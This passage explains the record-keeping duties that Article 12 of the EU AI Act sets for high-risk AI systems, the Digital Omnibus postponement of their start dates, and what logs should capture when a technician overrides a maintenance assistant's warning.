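Some operators will have a legal duty to keep records. Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use (*Article 12*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

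These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) gives its publication date as 24 July 2026 and its entry into force as 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new date depends on the type of system:

- For stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and biometrics, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.
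- For systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Some systems already on the market have a grace period, so the same date may not apply to every device.

Whether the duties would cover the maintenance assistant depends on its job. Annex III also includes safety components in the supply of water, so software that could stop a pump at a waterworks might count as high-risk. An assistant that looks up limits and drafts orders for a technician probably wouldn't, but the operator would need legal advice to be sure.

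Article 12 sets out what the logs are for but leaves much of their content to the developer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis think the records their system can log for each query are the kind of evidence the Act calls for, although they don't establish compliance. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of system events aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If the tablet warns that a work order names the wrong pump and the technician sends it anyway, the log should show that the warning appeared, how long it was on the screen and who overrode it.
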